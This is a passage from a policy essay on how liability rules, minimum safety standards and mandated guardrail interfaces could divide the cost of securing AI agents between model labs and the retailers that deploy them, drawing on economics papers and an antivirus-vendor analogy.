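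*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* considers a different kind of payment, in which a software vendor compensates customers for the cost of patching a flaw found before anyone exploits it. Under a similar rule for agents, the lab might reimburse deployers for guardrails they need only because of a known weakness in its model. In the example, the lab would then choose the $1 million fix over a $2 million bill for guardrails. In practice, one guardrail often both screens for attacks and enforces the retailer's own rules, so the lab and the retailer would argue about how much of the price was due to the model's weakness.

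### Requiring minimum protections

A regulator could instead require labs to build in certain protections. In the example, requiring the fix would produce the cheapest outcome without lawsuits. It would also protect small companies that would never buy a guardrail. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa favor regulation when parties can't tell who should prevent an accident, because a regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule even if no accident follows. They acknowledge that their analysis leaves out other problems with regulation, such as companies gaining influence over the regulator.

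*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety minimum that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe, because the general-purpose company knows the specialists will have to reach the minimum anyway and so does less itself. In one numerical example with three specialists, such a rule made the product less safe in two of the three uses. Adding a minimum for the general-purpose company prevented this.

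The backfiring effect doesn't occur in Tsoy's model, where safety minimums for either the lab or the firms leave total safety the same or higher, although very strict ones can drive companies away from the technology. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the two models represent safety costs, competition and bargaining. Neither Tsoy nor Laufer and colleagues tested their model on real companies, so it is uncertain which result applies to agents. But an insurer or regulator that requires every retailer to buy a guardrail, and requires nothing of labs, would risk the effect that Laufer and colleagues describe.

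How well a minimum safety standard works also depends on the test used to enforce it. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, but the industry still lacks a common test of how well agents resist attacks. Until there is one, a regulator could more easily check for specific features, such as complete logs and a pause before irreversible actions, than for a general level of safety.

### Requiring labs to admit outside controls

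The third remedy would require labs to provide the interfaces that guardrails need, such as hooks that run before an action and a stable identity for each agent. This is the complementary work that lowered the total cost to $3 million in the example. The requirement would also make it harder for a lab to exclude a competitor.

Microsoft's treatment of antivirus vendors shows that a platform can do this without admitting everyone. According to AV-Comparatives, qualified vendors get the same class of deep access to Windows as Defender, including the ability to start before other outside software. To qualify, they must hold certificates from recognised test laboratories, including AV-Comparatives itself. An AI lab could set similar conditions for guardrail vendors, which would reduce the risk of attackers getting in through a hook.

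Someone would have to decide when a lab's refusal was justified. *Delegation Rights* (2026) discusses a related question: when online platforms can shut out agents acting for users. It proposes making platforms responsible for "self-preferencing disguised as security enforcement" and for failing to give logged reasons when they refuse access. The same duty would suit a lab that turned away a guardrail vendor. The vendor could challenge the stated reason, and the lab could still exclude an unsafe product.

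Interfaces alone wouldn't help the small retailer that never installs a guardrail, and they wouldn't require a lab to fix a model that proposes bad refunds. If each lab designed its own interface, a guardrail vendor might also have to build and maintain a separate connection for every lab. It would probably start with the largest labs, so customers of smaller ones would have to wait.
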